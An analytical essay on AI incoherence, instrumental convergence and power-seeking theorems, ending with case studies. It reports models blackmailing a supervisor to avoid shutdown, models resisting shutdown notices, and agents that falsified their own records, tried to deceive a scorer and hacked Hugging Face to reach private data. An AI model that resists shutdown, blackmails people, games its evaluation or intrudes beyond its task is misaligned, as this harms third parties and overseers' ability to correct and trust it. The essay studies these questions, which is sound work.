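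They usually asked a model each question at least 30 times. The models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, all well behind the best models now available. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about an AI's own safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate.

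*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model produces it. This explanation is reasonable, but the pattern would still matter to anyone who relies on models for long tasks.

The results on model size were more mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less erratic on easy questions. On the hardest questions they were, if anything, more erratic, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

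Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replied that their measure of incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 therefore counts as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes mistakes. One of the researchers conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. Another, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, defended the measure because companies already work hard to reduce the total error, and the open question is what the remaining failures will look like. He argued that if they are mostly variance, a model that pursues the wrong goal will at least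 pursue different wrong goals on different occasions. He made an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake, which he said would be consistent.

RobertM also objected that the study practically assumes that systems don't deceive their testers. Sohl-Dickstein answered that deception would appear as bias, since a deceptive system consistently produces an outcome nobody wants. That is true if the researchers ever see the outcome, but a system that behaved well throughout the tests would show almost no error of either kind.

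None of these experiments looked for cycles like the purchasing agent's. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, came closer by having language models choose between many pairs of outcomes. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, and a single scale of value fitted their choices better. This supports the view that capability brings coherence, at least in stated choices. But the models had to choose one outcome from each pair, and a forced choice doesn't by itself reveal a preferential gap. To find one, researchers would have to improve one option slightly, as with the dollar and the egg, and see whether the choice changed. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a model can state consistent preferences and still act erratically during a long task.

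### How incoherence changes the danger

Incoherence makes it harder for a system to carry out a long harmful plan. If a plan takes 50 steps and the system has a 90% chance of sticking to its goal at each one, it will complete the plan about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. But useful projects have many steps too, so companies have good reason to raise the per-step chance.

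Greater ability can also make up for some incoherence. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein has suggested that an agent's effective capability in pursuing a goal is roughly its total capability times the fraction it applies coherently. On that rule, a system with a capability of 100 that applies 30% of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, while one with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it coherently has only 9.

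Incoherence does, however, make accidents more likely. In their summary of the study, Hägele and colleagues imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. The team confirmed that averaging several answers to a question, up to 32 in their tests, reduces variance, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be repeated, such as running a power plant. A system can also do serious harm without a workable plan, and its good behaviour may be as erratic as its bad behaviour.

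Erratic failures are also harder to find in advance. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 jobs, a company that tests it on 1,000 jobs has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model a million jobs a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day.

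## What instrumental convergence assumes

Instrumental convergence would produce a more uniform danger than erratic failures do, because agents with quite different goals would all pursue the same few means of achieving them. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive, since it can't finish its work if somebody destroys it. A paperclip maximiser that came to want fewer paperclips would make fewer, so it also has a reason to protect its present goal. Bostrom's list of these means also includes better reasoning, better technology and more resources, since each helps with nearly any goal.

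One of Bostrom's examples was a machine that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi. It might cooperate with people as long as doing so produced the most digits. But if it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". It wouldn't need malice or a liking for power to do this. Later writers, including Carlsmith, have grouped instrumental goals such as survival, money and knowledge together as power, because they all help an agent get what it wants.

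### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of intelligent agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity will permanently lose control of its future. Bostrom's definition moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, and the case for catastrophe also needs the third.

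Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people and the law matter to Thorstad too. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank to get more, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Similarly, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but won't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take years and probably fail.

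Suppose an AI system that schedules deliveries has a 90% chance of meeting its target for the year, and control of the company's budget would raise this to 95%. But trying to seize the budget carries a 10% risk that someone notices and switches the system off. If it tries, its chance of meeting the target is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, so it does better by leaving the budget alone.

Some people reply that a superintelligence could gain power easily. If the risk in the delivery example fell to 1%, the system's chance of success would rise to 94% and the attempt would be worth making. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is assuming something about the agent's desires. Each side is right about a different kind of drawback. Skill lowers the risk of getting caught, but a system that strongly disliked taking money without permission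 would leave the budget alone no matter how skilled it was.

The claim that power is useful also depends on a comparison, because an action helps only relative to some alternative. Nathaniel Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of Brett, who is more likely to get almost whatever he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he cooks and eats poison. That is no reason to be afraid of Brett unless those are his only choices. Similarly, enormous resources are better than none for almost any goal, but the frightening claim is that they are better than moderate resources. For many goals they aren't, since someone who wants a stick of gum can buy it as surely with one dollar as with a million.

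Bostrom's examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, where an agent can always achieve more with more resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. Even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better by seeking a moderate amount of resources, because seeking an extreme amount is harder and can fail in more damaging ways.

In the gum example, an agent that cared only about getting the gum would still take a million dollars to raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, provided that getting the money took no time and carried no risk. A modest goal therefore protects people only if the system stops when success is likely enough, or if the drawbacks of going further outweigh the gains.

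One could also support the claim about catastrophe by arguing that developers will deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad answers that the degree of misalignment matters. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone to get more. Thorstad also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would act like the machine in a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is told to find a quick cure for cancer and gives everyone tumours so that it can run more drug trials. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it understands the problem, but weak evidence about what a capable agent would do, because a system can know the right answer to a moral question without acting on it.

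### The power-seeking theorem

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize part of the argument. Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states, or situations. In each state it receives a reward and chooses an action, which takes it to another state. Later rewards count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every future step adds up to 9. An optimal agent always acts to get the highest possible total.

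The power of a state is roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many different reward functions (a reward function specifies how much reward each state gives):

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total − reward in the present state).

The formula leaves out the present reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction at the front turns a total into an average per step. Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that enters shutdown stays there and gets the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so shutdown has a power of 1/2. Now suppose the agent is in a room where it can settle in either of two states. It will choose the one with the higher reward, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the room has a power of 2/3.

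These figures depend on which reward functions go into the average. If every one of them gave its highest reward to shutdown, shutdown would have the greatest power. Turner and colleagues therefore proved a result about the shuffled versions of any reward function, in which the same rewards go to different states. Suppose the agent can go left or right, and the right-hand side contains a copy of everything on the left and something more. Whenever a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes right better. So at least as many of the shuffled versions favour right as favour left. This is what Turner and colleagues mean when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

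A similar result applies to shutdown if the agent maximizes its average reward over the very long run. In the video game Pac-Man, an agent that runs into a ghost ends in a single "game over" state, while one that survives can reach thousands of others. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among these states put the highest one among those thousands, so optimal agents usually avoid the ghost, even if they aren't rewarded for points.

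The same mathematics implies that a robot usually won't settle on any given spot on the floor, because some other spot is usually better. The robot can still cross that spot and move on, but it can't leave shutdown, so it has to avoid shutdown altogether.

The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds they can observe completely. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to hold more widely, and conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They did not prove this, and acknowledged they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

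Thorstad objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown could explain why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try, which is the part of the argument that needs support. And because "power" in the theorem means the ability to achieve one's goals, an agent that wanted only to save the whales would seek it too.

### What the counting does

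Suppose an agent can bring about any one of four outcomes, one of which is shutdown, and each outcome gets a random value. Shutdown will be the best outcome for 25% of such agents, so the other 75% will avoid it. With a hundred outcomes, 99% will avoid it.

Suppose that training gives 90% of these agents a preference for accepting shutdown and leaves the other 10% with random values. Only 75% of that 10% will avoid shutdown, which is 7.5% of all the agents. Adding more outcomes can't raise this figure above 10%. If training instead gives 90% of the agents tasks that shutdown would ruin, and leaves the rest with random values, 97.5% will avoid shutdown.

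The theorem holds in all of these cases, and the figure changes only because we know more about the agents' goals. So the 75% comes from assuming we know nothing about them. A 7.5% chance would still be alarming in a system that could overpower people, but anyone trying to show that the chance was 7.5% would have to study training.

The agents in the example don't need to be good at getting what they want. An agent that settled for any good enough outcome, or one that chose an outcome at random, would also avoid shutdown 75% of the time. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theorem to many such agents in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, because trained agents may be far from optimal. A system only has to be "retargetable", which means roughly that giving it a different goal readily changes what it does. The extension answers the objection that the theorem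 applies only to perfect maximisers, but it also makes it even plainer that the conclusion depends on counting.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their original paper that their count treats every shuffled reward function equally, although some are more likely to occur than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They added that it may be hard to find reward functions that don't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true but doesn't follow from their theorem.

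The count also depends on how we choose to divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If the example's three ordinary outcomes stay the same and Dreamland has 97 states, an agent with random values will prefer some part of Dreamland 97% of the time. By the theorem's reasoning, developers could make most agents harmless just by telling them about Dreamland.

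Nobody believes this, because a sensible agent would see that the dreams are much alike and value them similarly. But that answer relies on assumptions about what agents care about rather than on counting states. Once the argument needs those assumptions, the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer shows that agents will avoid it. The cube factory example raised the same difficulty with lengths and volumes.

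Even with the states fixed, shuffling an agent's values among outcomes may reveal little about the agent. Thorstad considers helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign those four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them a crime gets the highest value. It doesn't follow that Thorstad was lucky not to become a criminal, or that adding more crimes to the list would have made becoming one more likely. Thorstad therefore calls the shuffled values "motivationally inert". They would matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them.

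This is a good objection to the theorem, but it doesn't show that AI systems will have good values. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That is also a claim about training, and the story of the old lady supports it only if training an AI system is enough like raising a child.

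In an earlier version, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argued that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, so they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. Thorstad also objected that the theorems portray agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against it. This second objection is weaker, because a clever agent might still not care about those reasons.

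Turner has since argued against the claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality and not about "AI psychology". Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how a system decides what to do next, including its goals, habits and way of searching for plans. Reality determines which plans would work and how much success a system must give up to be safe, but whether the system gives it up depends on its psychology.

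Some people try to avoid the question of goals by arguing that almost any plan that achieved something superhumanly difficult would also kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task rather than the system attempting it. Suppose a thousand plans would work and 990 of them are dangerous. A system that chose at random among the thousand would choose a dangerous one 99% of the time. But a system that rejected dangerous plans would keep looking until it found one of the other ten, or would give up.

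Turner argues that "choose at random among the plans that work" is itself a description of how a system thinks. If no safe plan exists, any system that succeeds does harm, however it chooses. Even when safe plans exist, the rarer they are, the more a careful system has to sacrifice.

### Random desires and real choices

Gallow asks what follows if a superintelligent agent's desires are random, and finds less convergence than Bostrom expected. The agent may care about anything, including how it reaches an outcome. Given two complete plans with different expected consequences, it is equally likely to prefer either. Gallow still finds three ways in which its choices are partly predictable.

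Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance. An act that is certain to produce one outcome has the value of that outcome, which may be very high or very low. A gamble on a hundred outcomes has a value close to their average, so it is rarely the best or the worst option. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

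In many situations, Sia also tends to keep its present desires. If it keeps them, it can later choose whichever outcome it now prefers, while with new desires it might choose something else. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

Finally, Sia tends to pick options that leave it with more choices later. Suppose someone offers it a different prize on each of ten days, and it can take only one. The prize on the first day has a one in ten chance of being the one Sia likes best, so it will wait 90% of the time.

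Preferring more choices doesn't always mean preferring to survive. Gallow imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are random. Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it survives a round, it faces the same choice again. Far more plans begin with a round of roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably play. This result is so odd that it may have more to do with how plans are counted than with survival. Few real systems would care so much about how many rounds they had played.

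A reader of Gallow's draft argued that most agents with random desires would improve their technology and gather resources early, because both would give them more control over the world later. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with such a step, which would make it more likely, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, which would make it less likely. Gallow had no idea which effect would be stronger.

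The reader answered that comparing two plans doesn't show what most agents will do. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, while another begins by improving technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Random desires are equally likely to favour either plan, just as any two lottery tickets are equally likely to win. But someone who holds 999 of 1,000 tickets will almost certainly win. Similarly, if nearly all the plans that could turn out best begin with better technology, nearly every agent will begin by improving it.

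The reader also described a world in which every action has a known result and improving technology doesn't change the number of available actions. Neither of Gallow's effects applies there, but agents can get more of what they want by improving their technology. The reader seems to be right about that world, so even agents with random desires may converge on technology and resources, depending on what these make possible.

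### Positions that suit every goal

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original argument in a more general setting. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and cares about a finite number of final outcomes, but doubts that the risk of avoidable losses will force agents to become maximisers. Tarsney treats the agent's goals as random to represent ignorance about them. Every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, every pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

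On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In a weak position, an agent can give any one of them a 40% chance, leaving 30% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give any one of them a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. The strong position is better whatever the agent wants. An agent that wanted only one of the outcomes would accept a risk of almost one in three of losing it altogether to move from the weak position to the strong one, since two-thirds of 60% is 40%, the chance it already has.

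Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is practically certain to choose a position that extends its range of options in every direction. The agent is also more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and something more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, while a surviving one could usually produce the same result as its destruction by doing nothing.

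Gallow warned that such conclusions can become trivial. If "power" means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up, then power is always useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney's results avoid some of this criticism because they also imply that agents will sometimes give something up or take a risk to gain a stronger position.

Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so there may be no answer to which position gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets the agent give any one of them a 50% chance, leaving each of the others a one in six chance. The table shows two agents' chances of getting an outcome they like.

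| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three of the four | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one of the four | 33% | 50% |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while the agent that is hard to please wants help getting the one good outcome. To predict which position an unknown agent will choose, we would need to know which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions, by power or anything else, lets us predict which position agents with random goals are more likely to choose.

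The difficulty disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would always get the outcome they like. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly narrowing the range of outcomes an agent can bring about makes only a slight difference to how well it can expect to do. Predictions based on instrumental convergence are therefore more reliable for an agent that has a good chance of controlling almost everything, unless it already expects to do well without power or would have to give up too much to get it.

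In a world with many powerful rivals, even the strongest agent may have no chance of absolute power. Pursuing power is also risky, and may rule out other things the agent wants, as a political career rules out a quiet private life. In these circumstances, instrumental convergence predicts much less. The argument therefore applies only above some level of capability relative to everyone else. If it applies only to agents far more capable than their rivals, good behaviour by weaker agents is limited evidence about what stronger ones would do.

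An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the overall tendency to seek power may remain. But developers don't choose between these possibilities at random. Tarsney accepts that real systems may have values that make them unlikely to seek power, or that make any power they get harmless.

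### When people are the threat

An agent can have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, and would agree to any other topping one of them suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. One agent's power limits another's when they want different things and neither will give way.

That possibility provides a reply to Sharadin's gum example. A customer with a dollar has no use for a bodyguard in a peaceful town, but a bodyguard would be useful if robbers were waiting outside the shop. Likewise, an AI system with a modest goal may have no use for great power until somebody threatens to stop it, and people who can switch it off are such a threat. So even a goal that needs few resources can give a system a reason to seek control if its environment is hostile.

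*The Veto Variable* (2026) uses a similar argument against Gallow. If a goal takes time to achieve, an agent that shuts down too early is less likely to achieve it. This follows from the goal itself, so nobody has to assume that goals are random. Suppose a task takes 30 days and there is a 5% chance each day that someone will switch the system off for good. The system then has a 21% chance of finishing, but it would be sure to finish if it could safely disable the switch.

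The incentive depends heavily on the system's circumstances and goal. If the daily chance of shutdown were 0.1%, the system would have a 97% chance of finishing anyway, so it would gain little by interfering. Interfering would also gain it little if another copy could take over the task. If its goal were to work on the task until someone told it to stop, an early shutdown would not be a failure.

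Hostility also makes resistance riskier for the system. If people are ready to switch it off, it has more to gain from disabling the switch, but they are also more likely to be watching and to catch it. *The Veto Variable* accepts that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The reply about hostile environments therefore restores the claim that power would be useful, even for many modest goals, but not the claim that agents will pursue it. Whether they do depends on their other values and their chances of success.

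### The conditions

Instrumental convergence gives strong reason to expect an AI system to take control from humanity only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system chooses its actions for their effects on a goal, and keeps much the same goal from one situation to the next. It doesn't have to be a perfect maximiser.
- More power would make a real difference to that goal. The goal might be open-ended, someone might be threatening it, or the system might never treat its chance of success as good enough.
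- Training has not given the system a preference for accepting shutdown, or a dislike of taking control, that is strong enough to outweigh what it would gain.
- The system can win enough power to justify the cost and risk of trying. This is the threshold condition, and it depends on the strength of the system's rivals as well as its own.
- People would have to lose the power that the system gains, and would not willingly give it up.
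- The system would still have something to gain after it had secured a larger budget or disabled an off switch, so that it would go on until people could no longer regain control.

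## What AI systems have done when power or survival was useful

Researchers have tested some of these conditions by putting AI systems in situations where staying switched on, or getting hold of something off limits, would help with a task. The records usually show what a system did. But instrumental convergence is a claim about a system's reasons, which are much harder to establish.

Suppose a user asks a model for ten answers and starts to shut it down after the third, and the model blocks the shutdown. It may have an instrumental motive, meaning that it expects blocking the shutdown to help it finish. It may be obeying the instruction to give ten answers. It may be role-playing, having learned from stories how a threatened machine behaves. Or training may have left it with a habit of finishing tasks, which it follows whether or not finishing would do any good.

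Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts a system as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. The same test applies to lesser kinds of power-seeking, such as interfering with shutdown. Researchers can use the test by changing what the action would achieve and checking whether the system still takes it. Someone who carries an umbrella in case of rain, rather than out of habit, leaves it at home during a drought.

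### Blackmail in a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's experiments on 16 models from several companies. Each model handled the email of an invented firm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the case that drew attention. Claude 4 could infer from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

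In the main comparison, the model also had a goal that conflicted with the firm's new plans. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, none of the models blackmailed anyone, so discovering a secret wasn't enough to cause blackmail. Simple obedience doesn't explain the results either. The models got their goal from an instruction, but nobody suggested blackmail, and telling them not to use people's private affairs against them made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

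An instrumental motive poorly explains the results of another variation. The researchers kept the threat of replacement but told the model that its successor would share its goal. Replacement would then do little harm to the goal, so a system that wanted to survive only to pursue it would have little reason to resist. Many models still resorted to blackmail, although most did so less often. They may have valued survival for itself or been acting out a familiar story.

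In another scenario, the models could leak confidential documents to a rival firm whose goals matched their own. Some did so even when nobody was threatening to replace them, so they can't have done it to survive. An instrumental motive explains this result better than it explains the blackmail by models whose successor would share their goals.

Role-play is the hardest explanation to rule out. The emails contained little of interest besides the shutdown and the affair, which made blackmail the obvious next event in the story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They also had Claude Opus 4 consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

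That counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it knew that nothing was at stake. But the researchers didn't control which runs the model treated as real, so whatever led it to treat a run as real or not may also have affected how willing it was to blackmail. A model playing out a story might also treat the story as real.

In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues described earlier, Anthropic changed the training instead of the scenario, and misbehaviour on this kind of test nearly disappeared. The 96% rate therefore reflects one model's training and can't be assumed for every system clever enough to think of blackmail.

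### Models that kept working after a shutdown notice

In the best-known shutdown experiments, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a list of maths problems, fetching them one at a time. Partway through, the model saw a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems.

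Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. That isn't very surprising, because the user had asked for the answers and given the models no reason to think the shutdown mattered more.

The researchers then varied the instructions. Asking the models to comply with shutdown lowered resistance to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its work, it still resisted in 67% of runs. It resisted in 2% when they told it that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

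Schlatter and colleagues also found that some models resisted shutdown more when a warning said they would never run again. This looks like a motive to survive, but such a dramatic warning could also prompt a model to role-play.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that ambiguous instructions could explain the resistance. When they told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the operators were shutting them down to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

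If these models had been trying to save themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more. The result shows that, in this setting, any drive to survive was too weak to outweigh a clear request to stop.

The reply doesn't rule out an instrumental motive. A model that stays on because the user wants ten answers is obeying an instruction, but it is also treating its own survival as a means of carrying out that instruction, which is all Bostrom's argument requires. The reply does remove the alarming part, because these models gave up the task once they understood that people really wanted them to stop. In terms of the previous section's conditions, their preference for accepting shutdown outweighed what they could gain by resisting.

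Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain by ambiguity, since it resisted in two-thirds of runs after the clarification. Either a strong habit of finishing tasks or a strong desire to finish them would explain this. To tell these apart, researchers could inform the model that another copy will solve the remaining problems. A model that wants the problems solved would then have less reason to resist, while one acting from habit would probably keep resisting. Researchers could also send the shutdown notice after the last problem, when there is nothing left to finish.

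Thorstad gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from these experiments. They used one harmless task, clearer instructions reduced resistance, and most of what remained came from one of the thirteen models. Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve might count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are fair points about deliberate defiance. But someone who has to switch off a system in a hurry may give an unclear order, and a model that resists such orders nine times in ten is a practical hazard even if the resistance isn't deliberate.

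### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters to prove it had succeeded. The instructions forbade any other method. Contrary to the designers' intent, an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into using the specified flaw.

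The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees wrote with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but some of them found a way to leave one another messages. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. More than fifty agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

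The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct string for any of the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the test and expected a scorer to examine how they had obtained their answers, so instead of just submitting the string, hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive the scorer. Some tried to alter the practice programs, while others tried to alter the scoring process or the records of their own actions. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined falsified small parts of those records.

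These projects led to the attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Agents were looking for records from other runs of the test that might show how the scorer worked. They got into the company's systems on 11 July and eventually reached private data. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of those that had been using the message board when the attack began. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

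All of this was unnecessary because OpenAI had not switched on a scorer that read the agents' records. The agents could have passed just by submitting the strings they had worked out on the first night.

Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, described an attempt to steal solutions to the test. METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found a somewhat different main motive, though an agent could have more than one.

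| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason seemed to be to understand the scorer or get its code. For about 30, it was to find solutions or other agents' records.

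These counts are rough because METR had to rely on AI agents to read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or more, and didn't have time to check the classification in detail. Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and whose analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agents being studied. The 700 agents also read the same messages and influenced one another, so they amount to far fewer than 700 independent cases.

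The incident still rules out some explanations that the laboratory tests left open. The agents knew they were not obeying the people who set the task. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was beyond its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Role-play in an obviously fictional world is also a poor explanation, since the company was real and agents described it as real in their reasoning. But the test asked for hacking, which may have encouraged the agents to behave like hackers.

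Obedience to other agents is harder to rule out, because a quarter of the sample had an assignment from another agent. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose. A habit of finishing tasks must also have contributed, since OpenAI called the research model "highly persistent".

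But some of the agents' reasoning is hard to describe as mere habit. One agent had prepared an experiment on the scorer that might have helped the others. Before submitting its answer, it estimated that the experiment would improve its own chances in fewer than 5% of cases and might ruin them in more than 20%, so it removed the experiment. Agents also changed direction when something stopped looking useful. A leading coordinator had hoped to find a connection between Hugging Face's computers and the practice programs, and it seems to have lost interest when its helpers found none.

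### A prediction that came true

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which marks the book's first anniversary, recounts how swarms of agents coordinated "to cheat on tasks, acquire resources and internet access", and presents the events of the summer as bringing the danger closer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong discussion of METR's report, one of the site's curators said that the agents had confirmed a prediction people made long ago. According to the curator, they had worked backwards from an uninteresting goal, passing a test, to resourceful and deceptive behaviour that nobody had asked for.

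Much of the evidence supports that reading. The agents' goal didn't mention outside computers or other people's credentials, but agents in two-thirds of the sample wanted such things because they expected them to be useful. Ethical objections seldom stopped the agents in a record of more than a thousand transcripts. METR found one agent that refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious, and another that avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines but continued with the attack. In another case, an agent proposed politely emailing the owner of some private data to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a second agent vetoed it as unwanted contact or manipulation.

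The incident only partly confirms instrumental convergence, which is a claim about a wide range of goals. All of these agents had practically the same goal, and nearly all were copies of one model. The incident shows that a system with this training and this goal sought access that it considered useful, but it provides little evidence about how systems with other goals or training would behave.

The agents that METR studied also did not seek power without limit. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had expired and told the others or decided to wait. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its own systems over the following week, but METR's investigation did not cover those events. The evidence METR saw does not support the condition that a system would keep seeking power until people could no longer regain control.

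The evidence is weakest for survival. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the agents investigated "their own mortality", and they did study why the machines they ran on sometimes restarted. According to METR, they mostly hoped to use a restart to swap in an easier practice program or wipe an incriminating record, but they also began to back up their notes. Many agents risked their own runs to help the group. One agreed to end its run early for an experiment, even though it still had a very large budget, because it reasoned that its own prospects were already close to nothing.

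A defender of the thesis can explain this, since survival is only a means to an agent's other goals. An agent that believes it can no longer save its own score, and wants the others to succeed, has little reason to preserve itself. But a defender can give this explanation only after learning from the transcripts that the agents cared about the group. Before the incident, someone who knew only that each agent had a test to pass would have expected the agents to protect their own runs. The curator who said the behaviour had long been predicted also admitted to having had no detailed predictions of this kind.

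### A poor fit with the thesis

Arepo takes this flexibility as a sign that the concept is faulty. Arepo objects to the vague definition and argues that even the most favourable interpretation describes AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Arepo wants to replace the concept with something more grounded, but only hints at what that would be.

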